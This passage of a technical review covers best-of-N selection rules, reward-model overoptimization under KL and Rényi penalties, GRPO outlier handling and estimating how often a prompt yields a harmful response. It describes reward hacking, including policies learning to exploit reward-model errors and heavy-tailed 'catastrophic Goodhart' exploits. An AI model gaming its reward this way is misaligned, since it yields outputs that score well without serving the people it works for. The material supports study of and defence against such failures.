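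Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and used the same responses for both stages. The tasks were GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH, and the mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and the OpenAssistant reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single response, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. InferenceTimePessimism did better in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the reported uncertainty ranges overlapped in all but GSM8K with the OpenAssistant reward model.

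The comparison also favoured the new rule, because the rule used the best β for each combination while best-of-N was fixed at N = 8,192. A practitioner with enough labels to choose β could also have used them to choose a smaller N.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-Poisson, from Khalaf and colleagues, draws a random number n from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and returns the best of n + 1 responses. The selected response's score rank u has density

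(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u − 1)).

With μ = 9, the rule uses ten samples on average, and the selected response has an average rank of 0.901, compared with 0.909 for best-of-10. When scores are uniformly distributed, the rule's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the lowest possible for any rule with the same average score. Replacing scores with ranks makes any pool uniform, but the guarantee then applies to the average rank, not the average raw score.

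Best-of-Poisson does not prevent overoptimization. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose and then fell with μ, much as it does with N. Someone still has to choose μ, and HedgeTune is their method for doing so. It needs a set of responses with both reward scores and true-quality scores, and works as follows:

1. Convert the reward scores to ranks and pair each rank with the response's true quality.
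2. Write the expected true quality of the selected response as a function of the rule's parameter.
3. Find the parameter at which the derivative of that function is zero.

For best-of-N, the condition is

∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

where Q is the calibration curve. In the earlier example in which only 20% of the top 1% of responses are correct, the solution is N = 5.6, which rounds to the best value, 6. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune applies the exponential weights to ranks instead of raw scores. At the best λ, rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected responses, so favouring higher ranks any further would not help.

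HedgeTune assumes that expected quality has at most one turning point, but it can have more, for instance if the top 0.01% of responses in the example above are all correct. A zero derivative may also mark a minimum, so plotting the whole curve is safer. The labels are the same ones used to set a cap on N, but HedgeTune can also tune rules with a continuous parameter.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where true quality fell as the score rose. With the top 5% affected, from around N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% higher true reward than best-of-N. They then trained small reward models on preferences from a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In cases where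 best-of-N overoptimized, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward and stayed there. The best setting was to ignore the reward model and pick a response at random when the model was misleading throughout.

### Best-of-Tails

Neither λ nor β adapts to the shape of a prompt's scores. Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, moves between exponential and linear weights according to the upper tail:

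1. Sample N responses and divide their scores by an assumed maximum, so that each score r lies between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate κ from the top √N scores with the Hill estimator. A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median κ over all prompts.
4. Give each response the weight [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).
5. Draw one response in proportion to the weights.

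As α approaches 1, the weight approaches e^(r/λ). At α = 2, it is 1 + r/λ, which is linear in r but lacks the threshold of InferenceTimePessimism. A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, so the weight is (1 + r/(2λ))².

Hsu and colleagues justify the rule with upper bounds on the quality lost to scoring errors. For large κ, their bound for exponential weights grows quickly as λ shrinks, while their bound for linear weights does not. But the exponential bound comes from a series expansion that fails for small λ. At λ = 0.1, this bound implies that exponential weights can multiply the scorer's typical error by 3.5 when κ = 10 and by 1.5 when κ = 0.1. Integrating the weights directly gives 1.1 and 3.0, so the multiplier is larger at the smaller κ.

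When most responses already score near the maximum, no selection rule can favour the top one by much. At κ = 10, exponential weights with λ = 0.1 multiply a response's probability by at most 1.3. At κ = 0.1, they can multiply it by up to about 5,100, compared with 5.8 for linear weights. If a scoring fault gave one response the maximum score, exponential weights would do the most damage on light-tailed prompts, where Best-of-Tails favours using them.

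The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 responses per prompt and drew subsets of up to N = 1,024, averaging over ten trials. They tested three language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. They also used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and measured quality with a gold reward model. As N grew, accuracy under best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell, while accuracy under linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak accuracy than linear weights and largely avoided the later fall. Results on AlpacaFarm followed the same pattern.

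These tests do not establish that adapting to the tail caused the improvement. The main comparison included exponential and linear weights but no fixed α in between. Using α = 1.5 for every prompt would be the natural control, since it offers a similar compromise without estimating κ.

A monotone rescaling of the scores can also change the α that Best-of-Tails uses. Replacing each prompt's scores with ranks preserves the order of the responses but gives every prompt κ = 1 and therefore the same α. For the eight scores used earlier to illustrate the Hill estimator, raising the assumed maximum from 10 to 20 lowers α from 1.85 to 1.60 with κ₀ = 0.1, the value used for AlpacaFarm. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has a similar effect, although Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant undetermined.

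Such a shift does not affect Soft best-of-N or InferenceTimePessimism, as long as the assumed maximum shifts too. Multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing λ or β, but a nonlinear rescaling changes the choice. Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson use only the order of the scores, so no increasing transformation affects them.

### Stopping early without labels

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a rule for answers that are right or wrong. It needs only the scores:

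1. Sample at least 32 responses.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. Treat the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as incorrect.
3. If the lower group has the larger standard deviation, use the earlier formula to compute the crossover N* from the fitted means and standard deviations.
4. If N* is no larger than the number of responses so far, stop and return the highest-scoring one. Otherwise sample another response and refit, up to the planned budget.

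The table shows the results for a budget of 8,192 responses per problem. "Declining problems" are those on which the study found overoptimization.

| Reward model | Accuracy without stopping | With stopping | Declining problems, without stopping | With stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
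| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RewardBench 2 model | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule mainly saves compute. It recovered only part of the accuracy lost on the declining problems, where accuracy with the smallest Skywork model had been 16.3% at N = 256. One likely reason for the partial recovery is that the crossover can come long after the best N. With the same average compute, the rule matched or beat five versions of the stopping method of Kalayci and colleagues, especially with large budgets.

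The rule relies on the higher-scoring group being correct, but incorrect answers scored higher on average on 11% of problems. On most of these, incorrect answers also varied more in score. The lower group then has the smaller spread, so the rule never stops, although accuracy keeps falling. On 1.4% of all problems, incorrect answers scored higher but varied less, so the rule can stop just before a larger N would have given a correct answer the top score. Acting only when the two means differ by at least one point reduces these harmful cases to 0.4%, but it also reduces the share of problems on which stopping should help from 71% to 57%. Reward models also use different score scales, so a one-point difference is not equivalent across them.

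These percentages come from labelled answers, but the rule infers the groups from as few as 32 scores. The fit can produce two groups even when there is only one kind of response. A pool with a long lower tail, which is common, resembles a narrow high group plus a broad low one, and the rule permits stopping when the fit has that pattern.

### Is best-of-N suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is flawed even with a well-chosen N. Let ε² be the average squared difference between score and true quality over the base model's responses. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, so the average squared error of selected responses is at most Nε². The resulting loss in quality is at most about ε√N, and Huang and colleagues construct cases where it is nearly that large. A small N can also lower quality, because the sample may contain no good response. This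 loss shrinks roughly as 1/N.

Best-of-N balances its two losses when N is about ε^(−2/3), which gives a loss of about ε^(2/3), while InferenceTimePessimism can achieve a loss of about ε. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001, best-of-N loses 0.01 with 100 samples, compared with 0.001 for InferenceTimePessimism. For a fixed β, the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism holds however large N becomes. Performance can still decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level, and the ideal β depends on ε and on how rare good responses are, neither of which can be determined from the scores.

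The gap disappears when answers are either right or wrong, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A well-chosen N then also gives a loss of about ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues suspect this is why many of the differences they measured were small.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by changing two assumptions. They measure success by the true win rate, the chance that the selected response is better than a random one from the base model, and the scorer's error by δ, the chance that it orders two random responses wrongly. Both measures depend only on order, so rescaling the scores changes neither.

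Under these assumptions, the loss from scoring errors is at most about Nδ. Sriraman and Block prove that with the right N, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among rules that only sample and score responses. They also construct cases in which the χ² rule does far worse than the best alternative. The two papers' theorems are compatible because they concern different goals. The win rate is a natural goal for chat responses that people compare in pairs, but a poor one if a few responses could do serious damage, because a slightly worse response and a disastrous one both count as one loss.

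Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N overoptimizes when N is too large. They instead sample N responses and pick one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, the rule picks from the top 50. Sampling more responses locates the top 5% more precisely without selecting more extreme scores, so the guarantee no longer worsens with N.

In the example with a faulty top 1%, picking from the top half (M = 2) is correct 79% of the time for any large N, slightly better than the 76% from best-of-6. Picking from the top 5% is correct 68% of the time, and picking from the top 1% only 20%. M therefore has to be chosen as carefully as N. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when users do not need the freedom to keep increasing N.

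### Matching the rule to what is known

Of the inputs in the table, only labels can show directly whether a setting is too aggressive. Without labels, choosing a rule requires an assumption about the scorer.

| What is available | Suitable rule | What to choose | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for responses from the same model and task | Best-of-N with a cap, or soft best-of-N tuned with HedgeTune | N or λ, from the labels | The model, task or scorer changes |
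| Several scorers with different pretraining | Best-of-N on the lowest score or on the mean minus a variance penalty | Size of the penalty | The scorers share a bias |
| One scorer and its internal states | The caution method, which penalizes unfamiliar responses | Weight of the penalty | Bad responses look familiar |
| Scores only, with right-or-wrong answers | Early stopping with the two-group fit | Budget and minimum gap between the means | Incorrect answers score higher, or the groups are not real |
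| Scores only, with faults believed to be rare | Random pick from the top N/M, or InferenceTimePessimism with a large N | M or β, by judgment | Faulty responses fill much of the top slice |
| Scores only, with no such belief | Best-of-N with a small N | N, by judgment | The scorer is misleading even on ordinary responses |

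## What the tail implies when a model is trained on the score

The far upper tail of the scores matters more for training than for selection. Selection rules choose among responses already sampled from the base model, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to favor high-scoring responses and can make a response millions of times more likely.

### Training with a KL penalty

In each training step, the model samples responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The usual objective is

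average score − λ · KL(trained model ‖ base model),

where λ is the penalty per nat. The ideal solution multiplies each response's base probability by e^(s/λ), where s is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Soft best-of-N approximates the same distribution by sampling.

If the base model's scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the ideal solution raises the average score by σ²/λ at a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²). The gain is σ√(2·KL), so when σ = 1, a divergence of two nats raises the average score by two points. For exponential scores with rate 1, a solution exists only if λ is greater than 1. For Pareto scores, e^(s/λ) grows faster than the probability of a high score falls at any λ, so the objective has no upper limit and no solution exists.

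### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how true quality changes along the way. A 6-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and the proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score over the base model followed two formulas:

- Best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

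The constants a and b differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines more gradually. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it at N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a larger proxy changed only b, so it mainly delayed and softened the decline.

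Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to then lower it, so a safe KL limit for one method can't be carried over to the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. The gold score rose less for a language model with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

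*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require an explicit score.

### How much training the preference data can support

More preference data also led to better gold scores, but the 2022 study found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. They assume that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons are available, and that a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to a given prompt. For any training method with a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true quality is then at most

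σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part of this limit is σ√(2K), the same as for normal scores under the ideal solution. The data part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The best possible use of the data is to pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also construct cases that reach the limit up to a constant factor, including cases with noisy comparisons.

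The KL budget should therefore grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one adds risk without increasing the achievable gain. Because p is unknown in practice, the formula gives the budget's growth rate but not its size.

To test the data part, they sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the number of pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

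The results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, because over this range √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost a linear function of log M. √(log M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noise-free preferences, while log M fitted slightly better with noisy preferences and the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly under either form. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 25%.

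The experiments also did not train a language model on the proxy scores. They instead applied best-of-N and exponential reweighting to the sampled pools. The reweighting approximates the ideal solution of KL-penalized training, but a model actually trained on the scores may produce responses that no pool contains.

### When a small KL divergence allows a huge score

The square-root law depends on normally distributed quality. Kwa and colleagues studied what a KL penalty guarantees for other tails, and proved four results about training:

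- If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, some distribution of responses has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.
- If the scores are light-tailed, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.
- The heavy-tailed result also holds for a language model that writes one token at a time and receives a score for the finished text.
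- If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the ideal solution grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed.

When the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the first two results together imply that a model can reach an enormous average score while staying so close to the base model that its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

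A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose training moves 1% of the responses onto a kind of response that the base model produces once in 10¹² samples, and leaves everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats.

If training raises the probability of a score in the top 10⁻¹² to 1%, such scores become ten billion times more likely. This adds little to the KL divergence, which includes only the logarithm of that factor, weighted by the 1%. The effect on the average score depends on how high those scores are.

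| Base scores | Level exceeded once in 10¹² samples | Gain from moving 1% beyond it | Gain from the ideal solution at 0.22 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 7 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Exponential with rate 1 | 28 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 1,000,000 | at least 10,000 | no upper limit |

For the two light-tailed distributions, using the KL budget on one rare event raises the mean score less than shifting all responses slightly upwards. For the Pareto distribution, the rare event raises the mean far more, and rarer events are better still. Moving one response in 100,000 beyond a score of a billion also adds at least 10,000 points to the mean, but uses only 0.0003 nats.

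The reward models that researchers have checked mostly look light-tailed on ordinary text, so making a rare high-scoring response more common raises the average score little for the KL divergence it requires. Kwa and colleagues took the highest-scoring string that their adversarial search found and calculated that making it 1% of Llama's output would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

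### Objections to the heavy-tail argument

Many scores are bounded or clipped, and Kwa and colleagues agree that this prevents the failure described in their theorem. But a ceiling far above typical scores helps little. If scores stop at 10,000, moving 1% of responses to the ceiling still adds about 100 points to the average, at a divergence of roughly 0.13 nats in the Pareto example. The limit must also apply to each response's score. If developers apply a bounded function only to the average, a few extreme responses can still push it to a level where the function is nearly flat, and reducing the KL penalty then raises the training objective more than improving quality does.

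True quality may also be heavy-tailed, as with trading profits. A limit on KL divergence then restricts neither quality nor error, so the theorems don't show which of them produces the high scores.

In practice, the error usually depends on quality. The encouraging result for light tails assumes the two are independent, so it fails in that case, while the heavy-tailed result still holds because it doesn't need that assumption. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors may also tend to have low quality, which would explain why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though open reward models look light-tailed. They add that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the open ones.

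It is also unclear whether training would find such responses. The theorem shows that a dangerous distribution exists, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds. A run that samples ten million responses has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a response with probability 10⁻¹². If it did, a score of a million would stand out in the training logs. But training can approach such a response in steps. Once the model has learned to repeat a phrase twice because this scores slightly better, it is more likely to try repeating it five times.

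### Why best-of-N is less exposed

Best-of-N can't concentrate on one rare event in this way, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most N. With N = 1,000, an event with probability 10⁻¹² stays below one in a billion. Making it 1% of the output would take about ten billion samples per prompt.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this difference with an upper bound on how fast the expected score of best-of-N grows. It describes a tail by a number θ, where the chance that a score exceeds t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/c)^θ) for some scale c, up to a constant factor. A normal tail has θ = 2, an exponential tail has θ = 1, and smaller values allow heavy tails. The expected score then grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). Going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 doubles log N, which multiplies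 (log N)^(1/θ) by about 1.4 for θ = 2, by 2 for θ = 1 and by 4 for θ = 0.5.

A Pareto tail is heavier than any tail in this family, so the bound does not cover it. The bound also applies to the score, not true quality, so best-of-N avoids runaway scores at a tiny KL divergence but can still overoptimize.

Zhang and colleagues propose to give training a similar protection by replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

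D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(y)^α / Q(y)^(α − 1),

where P is the trained model's distribution and Q is the base model's. This measure penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. Moving 1% of responses onto an event with probability 10⁻¹² costs 18.4 nats at α = 2, compared with 0.22 nats of KL divergence. The ideal solution at α = 2 weights responses linearly above a threshold, as InferenceTimePessimism does.

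They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small proxy reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the order of the responses. With the KL penalty, the scores a stronger reward model gave the trained model's responses rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 they typically rose and then levelled off.

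The comparison used the same penalty weight for every order of Rényi divergence. Since Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, the runs with those orders had a stronger penalty for the same change in the model. A KL run with a larger weight would show how much of the benefit comes from using Rényi divergence itself.

### Spread and outliers in a policy update

Most training methods use the distances between scores, not only their order. If all likely responses to a prompt get almost the same score, training has little basis for favouring any of them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average within-prompt score variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, however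 accurate the scorer is.

Their experiments used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with six scorers on a common scale. Five were ordinary proxies. The sixth ranked every pair as the gold model did but compressed the differences, so its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. Despite its perfect accuracy, it raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate scorers. Across the six, variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in gold score after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the model's own responses correlated at −0.28. The negative sign is largely due to the compressed scorer. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

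A reward model also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and training on it raised its own score the most, but it did not produce the largest gain in gold score because it was inaccurate. Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can have a wide spread on one language model's responses and a narrow one on another's, so developers should measure the spread on the model they plan to train.

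Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt to remove these differences in spread. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that response's probability. A single outlier can change every advantage in the group. The table shows a group of eight with scores from 1 to 8, and the same group after a scoring fault turns the 8 into 100.

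| Score | Advantage, no outlier | Advantage, 8 becomes 100 | Advantage with bounded credit, 8 becomes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.47 | −1.17 |
| 2 | −1.09 | −0.44 | −0.92 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −0.41 | −0.59 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 1.09 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| 8 or 100 | 1.53 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

With the outlier, the update discourages all seven ordinary responses, including the good one that scored 7, and hardly distinguishes between them. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the outlier grows, its advantage approaches √7, or 2.65, while the others approach −0.38. A score of a million therefore has almost the same effect as a score of 100, which limits the damage from one extreme score. It also means that GRPO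 doesn't simply maximize the average score, so the theorems of Kwa and colleagues don't carry over to it directly. If an algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the outlier's advantage keeps growing with its score.

The last column applies the remedy of Li and colleagues. They subtract a robust centre from each score, replace the difference x with x/√(1 + (x/κ)²), which never exceeds κ in size, and then rescale. Here the centre is the median and κ = 5. The ordinary responses regain most of their contrast, but the faulty one still has the largest advantage because no rescaling can detect that its score is wrong.

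Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates tiny differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that if seven responses tie and the eighth scores higher, the eighth receives an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, however small the difference is. (The paper divides by 7 in the variance; dividing by 8 would give 2.65 instead of 2.47.) A rounding error in the scorer can therefore count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If all eight tie, the group gives no useful signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) points out.

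One alternative is to drop the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that changes the training objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping it improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Whether a narrow spread is worth amplifying therefore depends on how much of it is noise, and finding that out requires repeated scoring or quality labels.

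### Clipping and reshaping the score

Developers can also limit extreme scores before using them in training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this, using the model Gemma2-2B and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length.

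| Score used in training | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean. As the model learned to score higher, the mean and the ceiling both rose, so the model could always gain more score. Fixed ceilings worked better in a separate test, where lower ceilings gave higher win rates.

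The sigmoid method, called Preference as Reward, takes a response's score, subtracts the score of the starting model's response to the same prompt, and converts the difference into a Bradley–Terry preference probability. A lead of five points gives a probability of 0.993, and raising the lead to fifty adds less than 0.007, so the model has little incentive to pursue extreme scores. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores.

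These runs used a KL penalty of only 0.005. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 on the raw score, the proxy score fell and the win rate improved, so a stronger penalty might have prevented part of the collapse. Reshaping improved a run's best checkpoint only a little. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less. The effect was smaller under GRPO, and Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse even with raw scores.

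Clipping does not always matter. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied the clipping range of a learned reward from two points wide to unlimited on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy stayed between 52% and 58% with no clear trend, and training without clipping tied for the best result.

### Why the tail changes during training

A pool sampled before training shows how the scorer rates the base model's responses. Training shifts the model towards other responses, which may be unlike any in the scorer's training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes most of the fall in gold score to this shift. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped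 KL Regularisation* (2026) includes the shift in its theory of training.

Even a large pool covers little of the relevant range. At a KL divergence of 30 nats, the trained model's responses are, on geometric average, about ten trillion times more likely than under the base model. A pool of 10,000 base responses would very likely contain none like them, so the fitted tail extrapolates over many orders of magnitude of probability.

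Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to exploit a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose scores had a normal-looking upper tail on ordinary mathematics responses. They passed the generated token IDs straight to the reward model without the prompt, so even nonsensical text could score highly. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's scores first rose and then fell. Rényi penalties weakened both effects. The input format makes this an artificial case, but it shows that a light tail on ordinary responses doesn't rule out a heavy one on the responses a model learns to produce.

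Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons during training to update the reward model. If k updates divide the distance d evenly and the constants of the overoptimization curve stay the same, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. This prediction from the 2022 study is untested, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many updates.

Sampling and rescoring the model at regular checkpoints is useful even without new comparisons. Suppose the base model produces an exploit once in 10¹² samples, and training raises that rate to 1%. No realistic pool of samples from the base model could have revealed the exploit, but a pool of 1,000 from the trained model will contain about ten examples.

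## Estimating how often one prompt yields a harmful response

At the harmful end of the distribution, the scorer is a judge that rates how harmful each response is. Prompt risk is the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful according to the judge:

prompt risk = P(S ≥ c),

where S is the judge's severity rating of a random response and c is the cut-off for harm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the same quantity query risk. It depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

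Even a small chance that a prompt yields a harmful response matters if many people send the prompt. If the chance is one in a million and the model receives the prompt a million times a day, it gives one harmful response a day on average, and the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

### Counting harmful responses

The simplest estimate is the fraction of harmful responses in the pool. Even a pool without any limits how large the risk can be. A prompt with risk p produces no harmful response in m samples with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

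1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

Finding no harmful responses in 10,000 samples rules out a harmful-response rate above about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million samples with no harmful responses.

When the pool contains harmful responses, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of risks compatible with the count. The table shows 95% intervals for a pool of 10,000 responses.

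| Harmful responses | Estimated risk | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 to 0.00056 | 220 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00048 to 0.0018 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 to 0.012 | 1.5 |

(A footnote in Angell and colleagues misprints the upper end of the interval for ten harmful responses as 0.00018.) As harmful responses get rarer, the interval gets narrower in absolute terms but much wider relative to the estimate. The relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of harmful responses, so a 10% error requires about 100 of them. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this means 10¹¹ samples for an event with probability 10⁻⁹.

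Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests. The prompts included no special wording to get around safety training. The judge rated each response on a five-level scale from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the greedy response, which always uses the most likely token, was harmful, and the percentage for which at least one of 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1 was harmful.

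| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of prompts, not of responses. If each response to a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence about the tail of the distribution. The ranking of models can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per prompt, and less safe after that.

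### Extrapolating from milder responses

If the judge's severity scale is continuous, the milder responses carry some information about the harmful ones. One can fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the ratings above a threshold t, as for measuring tail weight, and extend it to the cut-off c. If a fraction w of responses exceeds t, the estimated prompt risk is

w · (1 + ξ(c − t)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes w · e^(−(c − t)/σ) when ξ = 0.

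Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses have a severity above t = 2, the fit gives σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, and harm begins at c = 6. The estimated risk is then 0.01 · e^(−8), or about one in 300,000. But with 100 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If σ is held fixed, the estimate is one in 36,000 for ξ = 0.1 and one in a billion for ξ = −0.1. The errors in σ and ξ partly cancel, so the actual range is somewhat narrower, but even the order of magnitude is uncertain.

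The severity scale must also distinguish degrees of harm around the cut-off. A five-level judge like the one for StrongREJECT is too coarse for fitting the tail, and a classifier's probabilities must first be converted back to an unbounded scale, as Zhou did for toxicity.

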